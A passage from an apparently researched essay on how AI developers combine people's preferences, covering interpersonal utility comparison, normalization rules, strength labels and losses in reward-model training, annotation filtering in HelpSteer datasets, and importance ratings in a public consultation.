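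Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on imagination. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the usual technical argument for making AI serve people's combined preferences. Suppose that an AI system and everyone it serves satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and share the same beliefs about the world. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

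$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

A system that meets these conditions behaves as if someone had chosen a weight for each person, which makes comparisons between people hard to avoid. However, the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Making them equal doesn't help without a common unit of utility, because tripling one person's utility function has the same effect as tripling their weight.

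The imagined gamble is meant to fill this gap, but two careful observers can reach different answers. Suppose one observer imagines life without a doctor and judges the opponents' loss to be three times the supporters' gain. If the gain counts as 1, she values the gamble at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and rejects the rule. The other thinks people without doctors would mostly find the same advice elsewhere, and judges the loss to be 1.2 times the gain. He values the gamble at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12 and accepts the rule.

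Harsanyi expected such disagreements to shrink as observers learned more. He argued that people's tastes come from their biology and upbringing, so observers who understood those causes would agree on what it is like to be each person. The philosopher John Broome replied in 1993 that knowing what causes a preference doesn't commit anyone to sharing it. A scholar and an athlete could both fully understand how their upbringings shaped them, and each could still prefer their own life. Better information would settle whether people without doctors can get advice elsewhere, but observers who agree on every fact about two lives could still disagree about which is worse.

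### Whether there is a fact to find

List's paper separates two claims that skeptics often conflate. A comparison is *underdetermined* if the evidence is compatible with more than one answer. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about which answer is right. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons*, a reply to the skeptics, stresses this distinction. The evidence may not settle how two people's preferences compare, yet still leave no doubt that there is a fact about how they compare.

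List imagines an investigator with far more evidence than any consultation collects, including every choice and gamble people make and common measures of their facial expression, heartbeat, brain activity and how readily they pick one option over another (the idea behind estimating strength from response times). Even then, identical readings would not prove that people had identical utilities. If we multiplied one person's utilities by 10 and supposed that each unit of utility produced a tenth as much visible reaction in that person, every observation would stay the same. We can use this evidence to compare people's utilities only if we assume that utility produces visible signs in the same way in everyone.

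Harsanyi argued that scientists shouldn't posit hidden differences without a reason, so if two people have similar preferences and react alike, we should assume that they feel alike. The philosopher Donald Davidson set out the skeptic's reply that we have no scientific reason to assume either a difference or a similarity in how they feel.

List argues that interpersonal comparison can rest on a convention that is reasonable but not proved, as translation does. The argument draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine. When two English speakers say "rabbit" on the same occasions, we take them to mean the same thing. One of them might instead mean "undetached rabbit part", with compensating differences elsewhere in her vocabulary. The evidence doesn't rule this out, so we rely on convention to do so, and nobody concludes that translation is impossible.

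Harsanyi's rule is a good answer to the claim that comparisons are impossible or arbitrary. It helps less in a typical consultation, where people visibly differ. The rule covers two participants who react alike, but not a case where one writes three angry paragraphs and another, from a place where people complain less, writes one polite sentence. The developer then has to judge whether they differ in how much they care or in how they express it.

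List's other suggestion is to choose some states of affairs and stipulate that they are worth the same to everyone. For example, a consultation could ask each participant how the medical rule compares with losing all access to chatbots for a month. If the developer stipulates that this loss is equally bad for everyone, it becomes the common unit. Someone who uses a chatbot daily will object that the loss is worse for them. Their objection is about fairness as much as fact. Willingness to pay uses money as the common unit, and people with little money can raise the same objection.

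### Just-noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth wanted to put utilitarianism on a mathematical footing. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive as a natural unit that counts the same for everyone. There is a smallest perceptible increase because nobody can detect arbitrarily small changes in how well off they are.

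Yew-Kwang Ng argued for this idea in 1975. He started from a very weak form of majority rule: a change is an improvement if at least half the people prefer it and nobody else notices a loss. Suppose a change in a two-person society raises one person's welfare by a just-noticeable amount and lowers the other's by slightly less than they would notice. The first person prefers the change and the second can't tell the difference, so it counts as an improvement. Since the unnoticed loss can be as close to noticeable as we like, one noticeable step for one person must be worth about one noticeable step for the other. Adding up such steps gives a utilitarian sum with a common unit. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have since derived a related rule, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to the size of their just-noticeable difference.

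Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with one sharpness for everyone makes nearly the same comparison. A developer who does this has in effect adopted Edgeworth's unit, usually without intending to. If a difference counts as noticeable when a person picks the better option 75% of the time, then at a sharpness of 5 a noticeable difference is about 0.22 in utility. A supporter's stake in the medical rule is therefore a little less than one noticeable step, and an opponent's is nearly three.

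Unlike most of the other proposals, this one offers something to measure, but it may not measure importance. Suppose an editor can notice forty steps in politeness between a chatbot's rudest and politest answers, and another user can notice only four. If each step counts the same, the full range counts ten times as much for the editor, even if rudeness upsets both of them equally. People who know a subject well or read carefully would get more weight than people who don't. Ng's argument would not persuade someone who thinks the editor's extra steps are trivial, because that person would reject the claim that an unnoticed loss for one person can never matter more than a noticed gain for another.

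### Normalization as a decision about fairness

Most practical methods use *normalization* rather than look for a natural unit. They rescale each person's numbers by a common rule before adding them up. The most familiar rule sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who call this rule relative utilitarianism, showed in 1999 that it is the only one that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over gambles. The rule cannot satisfy Arrow's original independence condition because a person's best and worst options set the scale for all the others.

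Some philosophers have read the rule that scales everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 as a measurement. List reports Daniel Hausman's view that if utility just means how far a person's preferences are satisfied, then everyone's utility is 1 when they get their most preferred option and 0 when they get their least preferred. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows that there are many other ways to set a common scale. It also distinguishes the claim that people's ranges of utility really are equal from two other reasons for rescaling. One is that it may be unfair to let someone with enormously strong preferences dominate, even if those preferences are real. The other is that people may need an equitable way to reach agreement when there is no fact about how their utilities compare.

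The reasons based on fairness are easier to defend. Few people believe that someone who is mildly curious about chatbots and someone who relies on one for medical advice have equal stakes in how it behaves, but many would accept that the two should have equal influence. If a developer justifies a normalization by fairness, however, the result shows which policy wins when everyone has equal influence, under one definition of influence, rather than which policy does people the most good.

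That definition is open to dispute because, as Sen noted, we could just as well set everyone's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Suppose one person accepts four of five responses and another accepts only one. Under Sen's alternative, the first person's gap between acceptable and unacceptable is 0.25 and the second's is 1, so the pickier person has four times the influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this kind of rule because it treats mirror-image preferences differently.

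They also reject equal ranges. Their article is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they argue that the same mathematics applies to comparisons between people. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, a single lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer even to save her family. A theory that sorts everything into permitted and forbidden uses its full range in almost every decision, while a theory with many degrees of right and wrong does so only in extreme cases.

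Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the *variance*, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. This gives less weight to all-or-nothing preferences. The two rules can pick different winners. In the hypothetical case below, forty people care only about whether a chatbot answers medical questions directly, which responses B and C do. The other sixty love A, hate E and have mild views on the rest. Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1, but equalizing the variance multiplies the sixty's utilities by about 1.54 relative to the forty's.

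| Response | Utility for each of the 40 | Utility for each of the 60 | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 60 | 92.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 86.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 64 | 76.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 46.1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal ranges B wins, and with equal variances A wins. Nobody's preferences differ between the two columns of totals.

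Equal variance has its own weakness, since it depends on how many similar options are listed. If the developer lists three versions of E instead of one, the multiplier for the sixty falls to about 1.31. B then beats A by 79.2 to 78.4, although everyone agrees that no version of E is better than B. Equal ranges are unaffected by duplicates but sensitive to a single extreme option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with duplicates by weighting each option by how likely it was to come up, judged before any other evidence. A developer has no obvious source for such probabilities. Even merging near-identical statements, as Anthropic's team did, would change everyone's scale.

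The developer must also decide whether to normalize within each question or across all of them. Within a single yes-or-no question, each participant has only two utilities, so either rule gives everyone the same gap between them, and the medical rule passes 60 to 40, as in an ordinary vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for normalizing across all the decisions that might arise, so that some decisions can matter more than others. They also prove that normalizing within each decision can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

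Normalizing across questions preserves the opponents' larger stake in the medical rule only if the supporters care more about something else. If every participant's full range across the consultation is already 1, the stakes remain 0.2 and 0.6, and the rule fails. But suppose the supporters care little about anything a chatbot does, so the medical rule is their largest stake at 0.2, while it is the opponents' largest at 0.6. Rescaling turns both stakes into 1, and the rule passes. The procedure preserves what each person cares about most but removes differences in how much people care overall. Quadratic voting does the same less visibly by giving everyone the same number of credits, as does the method of Ge and colleagues by giving everyone weights of the same length.

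Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that equal variance gives the best account of "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on that research, describes the search for a principled normalization as in a certain sense a failure. It also notes that under any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, people can sometimes gain by lying. For example, if everyone's ratings are scaled to the same range, a participant with mild views can gain influence by marking every option as either perfect or worthless. A developer can defend either equal variance or equal ranges, but should choose between them before seeing the results, since the choice can decide the winner.

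### Whether strength of preference should count at all

Even with a perfect measure of strength, someone would still have to decide whether to use it. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a majority that hardly cares should prevail over a minority that cares a great deal. He took the problem seriously but doubted that any constitutional device could solve it. For example, the US Senate gives extra protection to people in small states, whether or not they feel strongly about an issue, and gives none to an intense minority spread across the country. Group-aware consensus has the same limitation, because it also protects groups regardless of how strongly their members feel.

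The democratic argument for ignoring strength of preference is that all citizens have an equal claim to take part in a decision, however strongly they feel, so each gets one vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But his proof assumes that ballots record only the direction of each person's preference, so it doesn't show that fairness requires leaving out strength.

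A stronger argument is that people's feelings are a poor guide to what they are owed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available. People who have never had a doctor may no longer expect medical help and so report only mild dislike of the medical rule, while people who are used to good service may be furious about a small inconvenience. Weighing by strength would then favor those who already have more. It could also reward people for working up strong feelings, or for joining movements that stir up those feelings.

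Defenders of weighing strength can reply that equal votes don't give equal consideration to people's interests, as in the medical case. Some of the worry about equal standing disappears if everyone has the same total influence and chooses where to use it. An opponent of the medical rule could then give up influence over a chatbot's tone to have more over its medical advice. This treats people as equals while accounting for what matters to each of them, though it doesn't help someone with large stakes in every question. Adapted preferences are harder to deal with, but they distort votes too, since someone who has given up on medical help may not vote against the rule.

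Preferences about other people's lives raise a separate difficulty. Suppose the sixty supporters never ask a chatbot about their health but dislike the thought of others doing so. If each feels this strongly enough to count as a gain of 0.5, their total gain is 30, which exceeds the opponents' loss of 24. The rule then raises average utility, even though it affects only the forty people it harms. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called such preferences external and argued that counting them undermines the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive, because how well a person fares then depends on what others think they deserve. Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, also excluded hostile preferences such as malice and envy.

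Excluding every external preference would go too far. These preferences include a parent's concern for a child, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' discussion of socially formed preferences illustrates, and a citizen's wish that a chatbot treat suicidal strangers with care. Most questions in a public consultation on AI behavior concern other people's conversations. A developer can at least separate the two kinds of preference by asking participants how a rule would affect their own use and, separately, what they think the rule should be for everyone. Adding up strength makes more sense for answers to the first question, which are about the participant's own gains and losses, than for answers to the second, which are judgments that a person can hold passionately without having anything to lose.

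### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this distinction as part of a broader argument that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. They separate preferences about one's own welfare, preferences about what is best overall, and the answers a particular method happens to collect. In their example, most users would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up users' answers might give a fair estimate of their immediate enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories, because copyright holders have a claim that doesn't depend on how many people oppose them. The researchers suggest that people with such claims might have a veto. For judgments about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about it.

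Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any comparison of utilities across people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. They propose replacing aggregation with a *contractualist* approach, in which the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. These should be standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They expect people to find this easier than agreeing on a single scale for everyone's gains and losses. If people can't agree, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or people could use separate systems where their choices don't affect others much.

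This approach works well when a minority has a claim that a majority shouldn't override, or when people can go their separate ways, but it still requires comparisons between people. To decide whether the forty people without doctors could reasonably reject the medical rule, someone has to ask how much it would burden them and how much the sixty would lose without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such a comparison when they say that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. They also cite Anthropic's public constitution as a step toward aligning AI with principles instead of preferences, but its principles were chosen by counting votes.

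Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a developer uses from the standard we should use to judge the result. On that view, strength ratings are evidence of how a rule would affect people. A developer who learns that forty people strongly oppose a medical rule can ask why, find out that they have no doctor, and write an exception for them without adding their ratings to anyone else's.

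## Strength labels on pairwise comparisons

The simplest way to collect evidence of how much people care is to add a question to a pairwise comparison. After choosing the better of two responses, the participant marks it as "slightly better" or "much better". This *strength label* takes seconds to give, and developers have collected labels on well over a million comparisons. However, the labels are limited evidence of the public's preferences, because developers collected them to train more capable chatbots and used paid annotators who judged responses against written guidelines.

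### How developers collect labels

When Meta built its language model Llama 2 in 2023, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label combines indifference and indecision, as "Pass / Unsure" does on Polis.

Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia used a scale without that label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with 1 for "slightly better" and 2 for "better". The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. Annotators could also reject both responses as invalid, and they wrote a short reason for each choice.

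The annotators picked from an ordered list of phrases, which gives ordinal data. The researchers made the data cardinal by numbering the phrases, and their numbers make "much better" worth three times as much as "slightly better", a ratio the annotators never gave.

### Two ways to use a label in training

A reward model learns by reducing its *loss*, a number that grows as its scores fit the human judgments less well. Let $d$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let $\sigma(d)$ be the Bradley-Terry probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The regular loss for one judgment is

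$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\ln \sigma(d)$$

A developer can insert the label $m$ in two places. The *margin loss*, which Meta used for Llama 2, puts it inside the Bradley-Terry term:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(d - m)$$

The *scaled loss*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, puts it outside as a weight:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(d)$$

Suppose an annotator marks one response as much better than the other, so $m = 3$, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The regular loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 2.13, because the gap is 2 points short of the margin. The scaled loss is 0.94, three times the regular loss.

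The margin loss uses the label as information about how far apart the scores should be, which assumes that the label numbers and the scores share a unit. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. A developer who sets the margins for "slightly better" and "much better" at 1 and 3 is roughly assuming that the labels correspond to those rates.

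The scaled loss uses the label to decide how much each judgment counts, which has the same effect as entering a "much better" judgment three times and a "slightly better" judgment once. It makes no assumption about the size of the gap between the two responses, but it does assume that one strong judgment should have as much influence as three weak ones.

Neither loss sets a target for the gap between the two responses' rewards. If everyone prefers the same response, both losses keep falling as the gap grows, even when every label is "slightly better". The labels matter because a reward model can't fit all its data perfectly, and they affect which judgments it fits at the expense of others. The choice of loss matters most when the judgments conflict.

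### What each loss does when people disagree

Suppose one person marks response A as much better than B, and two people mark B as slightly better than A. If each judgment enters the training data separately, the regular loss puts B ahead by 0.69. The scaled loss puts A ahead by 0.41, because it gives A a total weight of 3 and B a total weight of 2. The margin loss widens B's lead to 1.03.

When the two scores are equal, a "much better" judgment pushes them apart three times as hard as a "slightly better" one under the scaled loss. Under the margin loss, the push is $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.95 for a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a margin of 1, so the stronger judgment counts only 1.3 times as much. For any margin, this push is at least 0.5 and less than 1, so one person can never outweigh two.

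In the medical example, suppose the sixty supporters of the rule and the forty opponents compare a response that follows the rule with one that doesn't. The table shows how far each loss puts the rule-following response ahead, for four combinations of labels:

| Label from each of the 60 supporters | Label from each of the 40 opponents | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
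| Slightly better | Slightly better | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Slightly better | Much better | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| Much better | Slightly better | 0.41 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Much better | Much better | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 |

The second row matches the original stakes, and there only the scaled loss puts the rule behind. Under the margin loss, the rule's lead grows from 0.40 to 2.40 when the stakes are swapped, but the rule is ahead in both cases. The scaled loss only compares one side's total with the other's, so the lead is the same whether everybody cares slightly or everybody cares a lot.

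The scaled loss can also correct the error that Borda scores produced with three options, where regular training ranked B above A. If the 51 people who favored A rate it much better than B and C, and people rate every other preference as slight, the scaled loss puts A about 0.6 ahead of B.

With two options, the scaled loss favors the one with the larger sum of labels. This option also has the higher average utility if the labels are proportional to people's utility differences, measured in a unit that everyone shares. The weights of 1, 2 and 3 therefore compare strength of preference between people, though developers rarely present them that way. In the second row of the table, the result depends on whether one "much better" judgment is worth more than 1.5 "slightly better" judgments, the break-even ratio for 60% support.

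A three-step scale also limits how large a difference in stakes people can report. With weights from 1 to 3, a minority smaller than 25% loses even if all its members choose the top label and everyone else chooses the bottom one. Under the margin loss with margins of 1 and 3, the minority must be about 43% to win. For a rule on suicidal crises, the stakes could plausibly be a hundred times higher for some people than for others, and these labels could not show that difference.

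### Whether labels improve trained models

Meta tested two sets of margins for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, a small set running from 0 to 1 and a large one from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the annotator had chosen, on comparisons held back from training:

| Label on the test comparison | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
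|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped a little, mostly where annotators saw a large difference. The first column is better evidence that the labels mean something, because a reward model that never used them still predicted annotators' choices far more often when the label was strong than when it was weak. The large margin pushed scores toward two extremes, and Meta's researchers warned that later stages of training can be sensitive to such shifts.

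Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because its benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew. Annotators still labeled strength, but Meta trained only on comparisons marked "better" or "significantly better". This filter makes sense for removing near-ties in quality, but in a public consultation it would exclude everyone with a mild preference. If the sixty supporters of the medical rule marked their preference as slight, only the forty opponents' ratings could count.

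The scaled loss had the highest scores in the best-known comparison of the three losses. Wang and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response counts as correct. The models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 before this training, the scores were 92.7 with the regular loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

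The advantage is small and may partly come from choosing the best of several results. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss, saved several versions of each model and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. The scaled loss also scored lower than the regular one on reasoning tasks, 96.0 against 97.9. When the researchers used the three losses to train chatbots directly, without a separate reward model, the chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard test, which had a margin of error of about 3 points.

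*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same team's next dataset, which has more than 40,000 comparisons and uses the same labels. The team adopted its scaled loss because of the earlier result. It also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models already scored close to the maximum and could exploit quirks in how the benchmark's answers were formatted. The main evidence for the scaled loss therefore comes from a benchmark that the team no longer trusts for comparing strong reward models.

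Newer tests of margins show a modest gain that depends on the model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained chatbots on HelpSteer3 with and without margins, then used a reward model to judge their answers to 800 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, a small chatbot trained with margins beat the version trained without them 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. A larger one won 54.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%).

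The improvement was bigger when training also corrected for response length and learned a separate scale for each prompt, which allows for judgments being noisier on some prompts than others. With both changes, the larger chatbot won 65.3% of contests against one trained the ordinary way, compared with 56.6% without the learned scale.

These experiments show that strength labels can make a reward model somewhat better at recognizing good answers, but not that it gets better at serving people whose interests conflict. RewardBench treats one response in each pair as correct for everyone, and the judge in the 2026 tests gives each response a single score.

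### Quality gaps and personal stakes

The annotation guidelines for HelpSteer2 define the labels by how much the responses differ in quality. Annotators should consider first how well each response follows the prompt's instructions, then its factual correctness, then its formatting and clarity. They should choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. They should choose "slightly better" when the difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference", and only if the two responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If the responses are otherwise equal, annotators should pick the shorter one.

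Under these rules, an annotator who cares deeply about a matter of taste or values must still choose the weakest label. If two responses to a grieving user are equally accurate but one includes a religious consolation that the annotator finds offensive, the guidelines allow at most a middling label unless the consolation breaks an instruction. An annotator with no interest in Portuguese tax law must mark a correct answer about it as much better than an incorrect one.

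The annotators seem to have followed the instructions. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a pair's strength label and the difference in helpfulness ratings, which annotators had given to each response separately. For 93% of the strongest preferences, the two ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale. A language model classified 78% of the written reasons as discussing helpfulness, 61% as discussing correctness, and about 6% as mentioning qualities such as friendliness or humor.

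A quality gap can be a fair guide to stakes when people want the same thing, since most users lose more from a badly wrong answer than from a clumsy one. But it is a poor guide for the questions in a public consultation. If two chatbots both give accurate medical information but one refuses to discuss treatment, annotators rate the difference according to their guidelines, whether or not they have a doctor, even though the refusal may matter more to someone without one.

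The labels also don't show whether a strong judgment reflects a large difference or merely a clear one. Khorasani and colleagues compare reading the margin as a distance in the reward model's score units with reading it as a distance relative to the noise in people's judgments, which resembles Edgeworth's unit of just-noticeable steps. On 800 prompts, small chatbots trained under the first and second readings won 55.9% and 56.9% of contests, and larger ones won 55.8% and 53.3%, so neither reading is clearly better.

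Existing data can't settle the question either, because telling size from noise requires several comparisons of responses to the same prompt, with labels that don't add up. For example, A might be labeled slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, yet A only slightly better than C. Leaving aside faulty records that compare a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found that only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3's training data met the condition they derived. None of the prompts in HelpSteer2 did.

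### How filtering removes conflicts

The annotators for HelpSteer2 often disagreed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Large differences between annotators lower it more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw labels and 0.878 after the researchers cleaned the data.

To clean the data, they kept the three labels closest to one another for each pair. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three labels spanned more than 2 points. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three labels and rounded the result to a whole number, then excluded the 22% of these pairs that came out at zero.

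Together, these steps ensure that in every pair that reached the reward model, the labels the researchers kept all favored the same response. Because the scale has no zero, two opposing labels can lie within 2 points of each other only if one is −1 and the other is 1. Three labels that mix −1 and 1 average to a third of a point in one direction or the other, which rounds to zero. The example of one "much better" against two "slightly better" would have been removed because its labels span 4 points.

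The procedure kept some pairs after discarding their dissenting labels. Suppose two of five annotators mark A as much better and the other three mark B as slightly better. The labels sum to 6 for A and 3 for B. The procedure keeps the three matching labels, discards the two strong ones and records that B is slightly better, which is the same pattern as in the medical rule.

The filter was reasonable for the researchers' purpose. If one answer is correct, an annotator who strongly prefers the other has probably made a mistake. Keeping the 10% of pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best reward model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the labels for each pair lowered it further, to 92.3. But a model scores higher on a test built on agreed answers if it ignores dissent, whether the dissent is a mistake or a real difference in interests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used much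 the same filter for HelpSteer3. They explained that wide disagreement suggests either that annotators had missed something or that a task was "overly subjective", but subjective tasks are the ones developers ask the public about.

The filter also undermines an audit of HelpSteer3's labels. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's label at a time and looked at cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. When the remaining labels were weak, with an average strength of 1 to 1.5, the hidden label favored the same response 96.35% of the time. When they were stronger, agreement was 100% across 3,929 hidden labels. The researchers conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices, but note that this doesn't make the steps between labels equal.

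However, the filter guarantees the 100% agreement. If one of the remaining annotators chose "better" or "much better", a hidden label in the other direction would be at least 3 points away, so the filter would have removed the pair. Hidden annotators could disagree only where everyone else had chosen "slightly better". To test whether strong labels are more reliable, someone would have to repeat the audit on the unfiltered labels.

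### Keeping finer ratings and disagreement

A study presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took the opposite approach and kept the disagreement. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated single responses on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the ratings are not strength labels on pairs. But the study tests the same two choices: how much detail to record and what to do when people differ.

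The researchers prepared three versions of the toxicity ratings, with five points, three points and two points (agree or disagree), and trained seven language models on each. Training reduced the toxicity score of the models' output by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Participants had always answered on the five-point scale, so the comparison shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, not how people would have answered a simpler question. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so those models had less training data.

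The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229. Taking the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, using one person's rating by 0.146, and using only the responses on which all raters agreed by 0.039. The last figure is low partly because raters gave identical ratings in only about 15% of cases, which left little data. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging worked much better than using one person's rating even though both leave one rating per response.

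Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, whereas in HelpSteer2 disputed items made the reward model worse. The results differ partly because the researchers had different goals. The HelpSteer2 researchers wanted to identify the better answer, while Ali and colleagues wanted less toxic output, and a rating from one offended person can help with that even if two others saw no problem. Neither goal is to maximize average utility. A model that produces less toxic text may serve some participants worse, and Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to score toxicity instead of asking the participants whether they preferred the result.

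### Vote counts as a substitute

Many datasets have no strength labels but do record how many people voted for each response. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use these counts to decide how far apart two responses should be. Ordinary training treats the response with more votes as the winner with a probability of 1. Their method replaces this with an estimate of the share of people who prefer it:

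$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the two responses, and $c$ is a constant that pulls small samples toward an even split. With $c = 1$, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and one of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. The reward model learns a wide gap in reward for the first pair and almost none for the second.

The method recovers information about how many people prefer a response, which developers lose when they record only the majority's choice. It does not measure how strongly those people prefer it. Cho and colleagues used votes on comments from the forum Reddit, where a comment's vote count also depends on how many people saw it.

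The results don't show much benefit from the counts themselves. After ordinary training, LLaMA 7B's answers to a set of general instructions beat those of the starting model 32.7% of the time. Training with the counts raised this to 55.4%, but a simpler method that ignores the counts and assumes every recorded preference has the same 30% chance of being wrong reached 52.1%. Most of the gain on that test therefore came from making the training less certain about every pair. With the smaller model Pythia 2.8B, the difference between training with the counts and ordinary training was within the margin of error.

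### Comparing one person's label with another's

Even if a developer kept every label and asked about personal stakes, people might use the same labels differently. HelpSteer3 may show this. Wang, Zeng and colleagues hired one company's annotators for general, science and coding tasks and another's for tasks in languages other than English. Overall labels clustered around "better" for the first company's tasks and around zero for the second's. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to make bolder judgments, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between responses.

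If training is the explanation, the scaled loss gives an annotator who habitually says "better" twice the influence of one who habitually says "slightly better". In a public consultation, these habits might vary with culture, language or temperament. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The gaps could reflect different reactions to the responses, different uses of the scale or both, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

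A developer could normalize the labels, for example by dividing each person's labels by that person's average. Someone who always says "much better" would then have the same total influence as someone who always says "slightly better". But like other normalizations, this removes differences in how much people care overall, and with only one label per person it produces an ordinary vote.

Changing the question would help more than changing the loss. A developer could ask participants how much it would matter to them if the chatbot gave the response they didn't choose, instead of how much better one response is, and describe each label by its consequences. "A great deal" might mean that the participant would stop using the chatbot for that purpose. Shared descriptions reduce differences in how people use words, though a participant with no alternative to the chatbot could suffer greatly and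 still keep using it. A developer could also replace the words with another unit, by asking for a sum of money or timing people's choices, or have participants rate the importance of a whole issue so they don't have to label each pair.

The developer should then store each person's label separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a minority's strong preferences, and try several weights. The result for the medical rule changes at a weight of 1.5, so a developer who can defend only the claim that "much better" means at least twice "slightly better" can still reject the rule. With 75% support, the result would depend on whether the weight was above or below 3, and no wording of the labels is precise enough to settle that.

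## Importance ratings and how they are added up

A strength label applies to one pair of responses, so a developer who writes a third response has to ask raters again. An *importance rating* applies to a criterion, such as "cite evidence", which the developer can check in any response. OpenAI collected such ratings in the study described earlier, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the ratings in *CoVal* in January 2026, with a rule for adding them up.

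### What participants rated

After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants read six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 to +10, using positive ratings for criteria a response should meet and negative ratings for those it should avoid. The size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

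In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. "Warn the user about the legal risks" has a positive average rating, and a suggestion to pay men more has a negative one.

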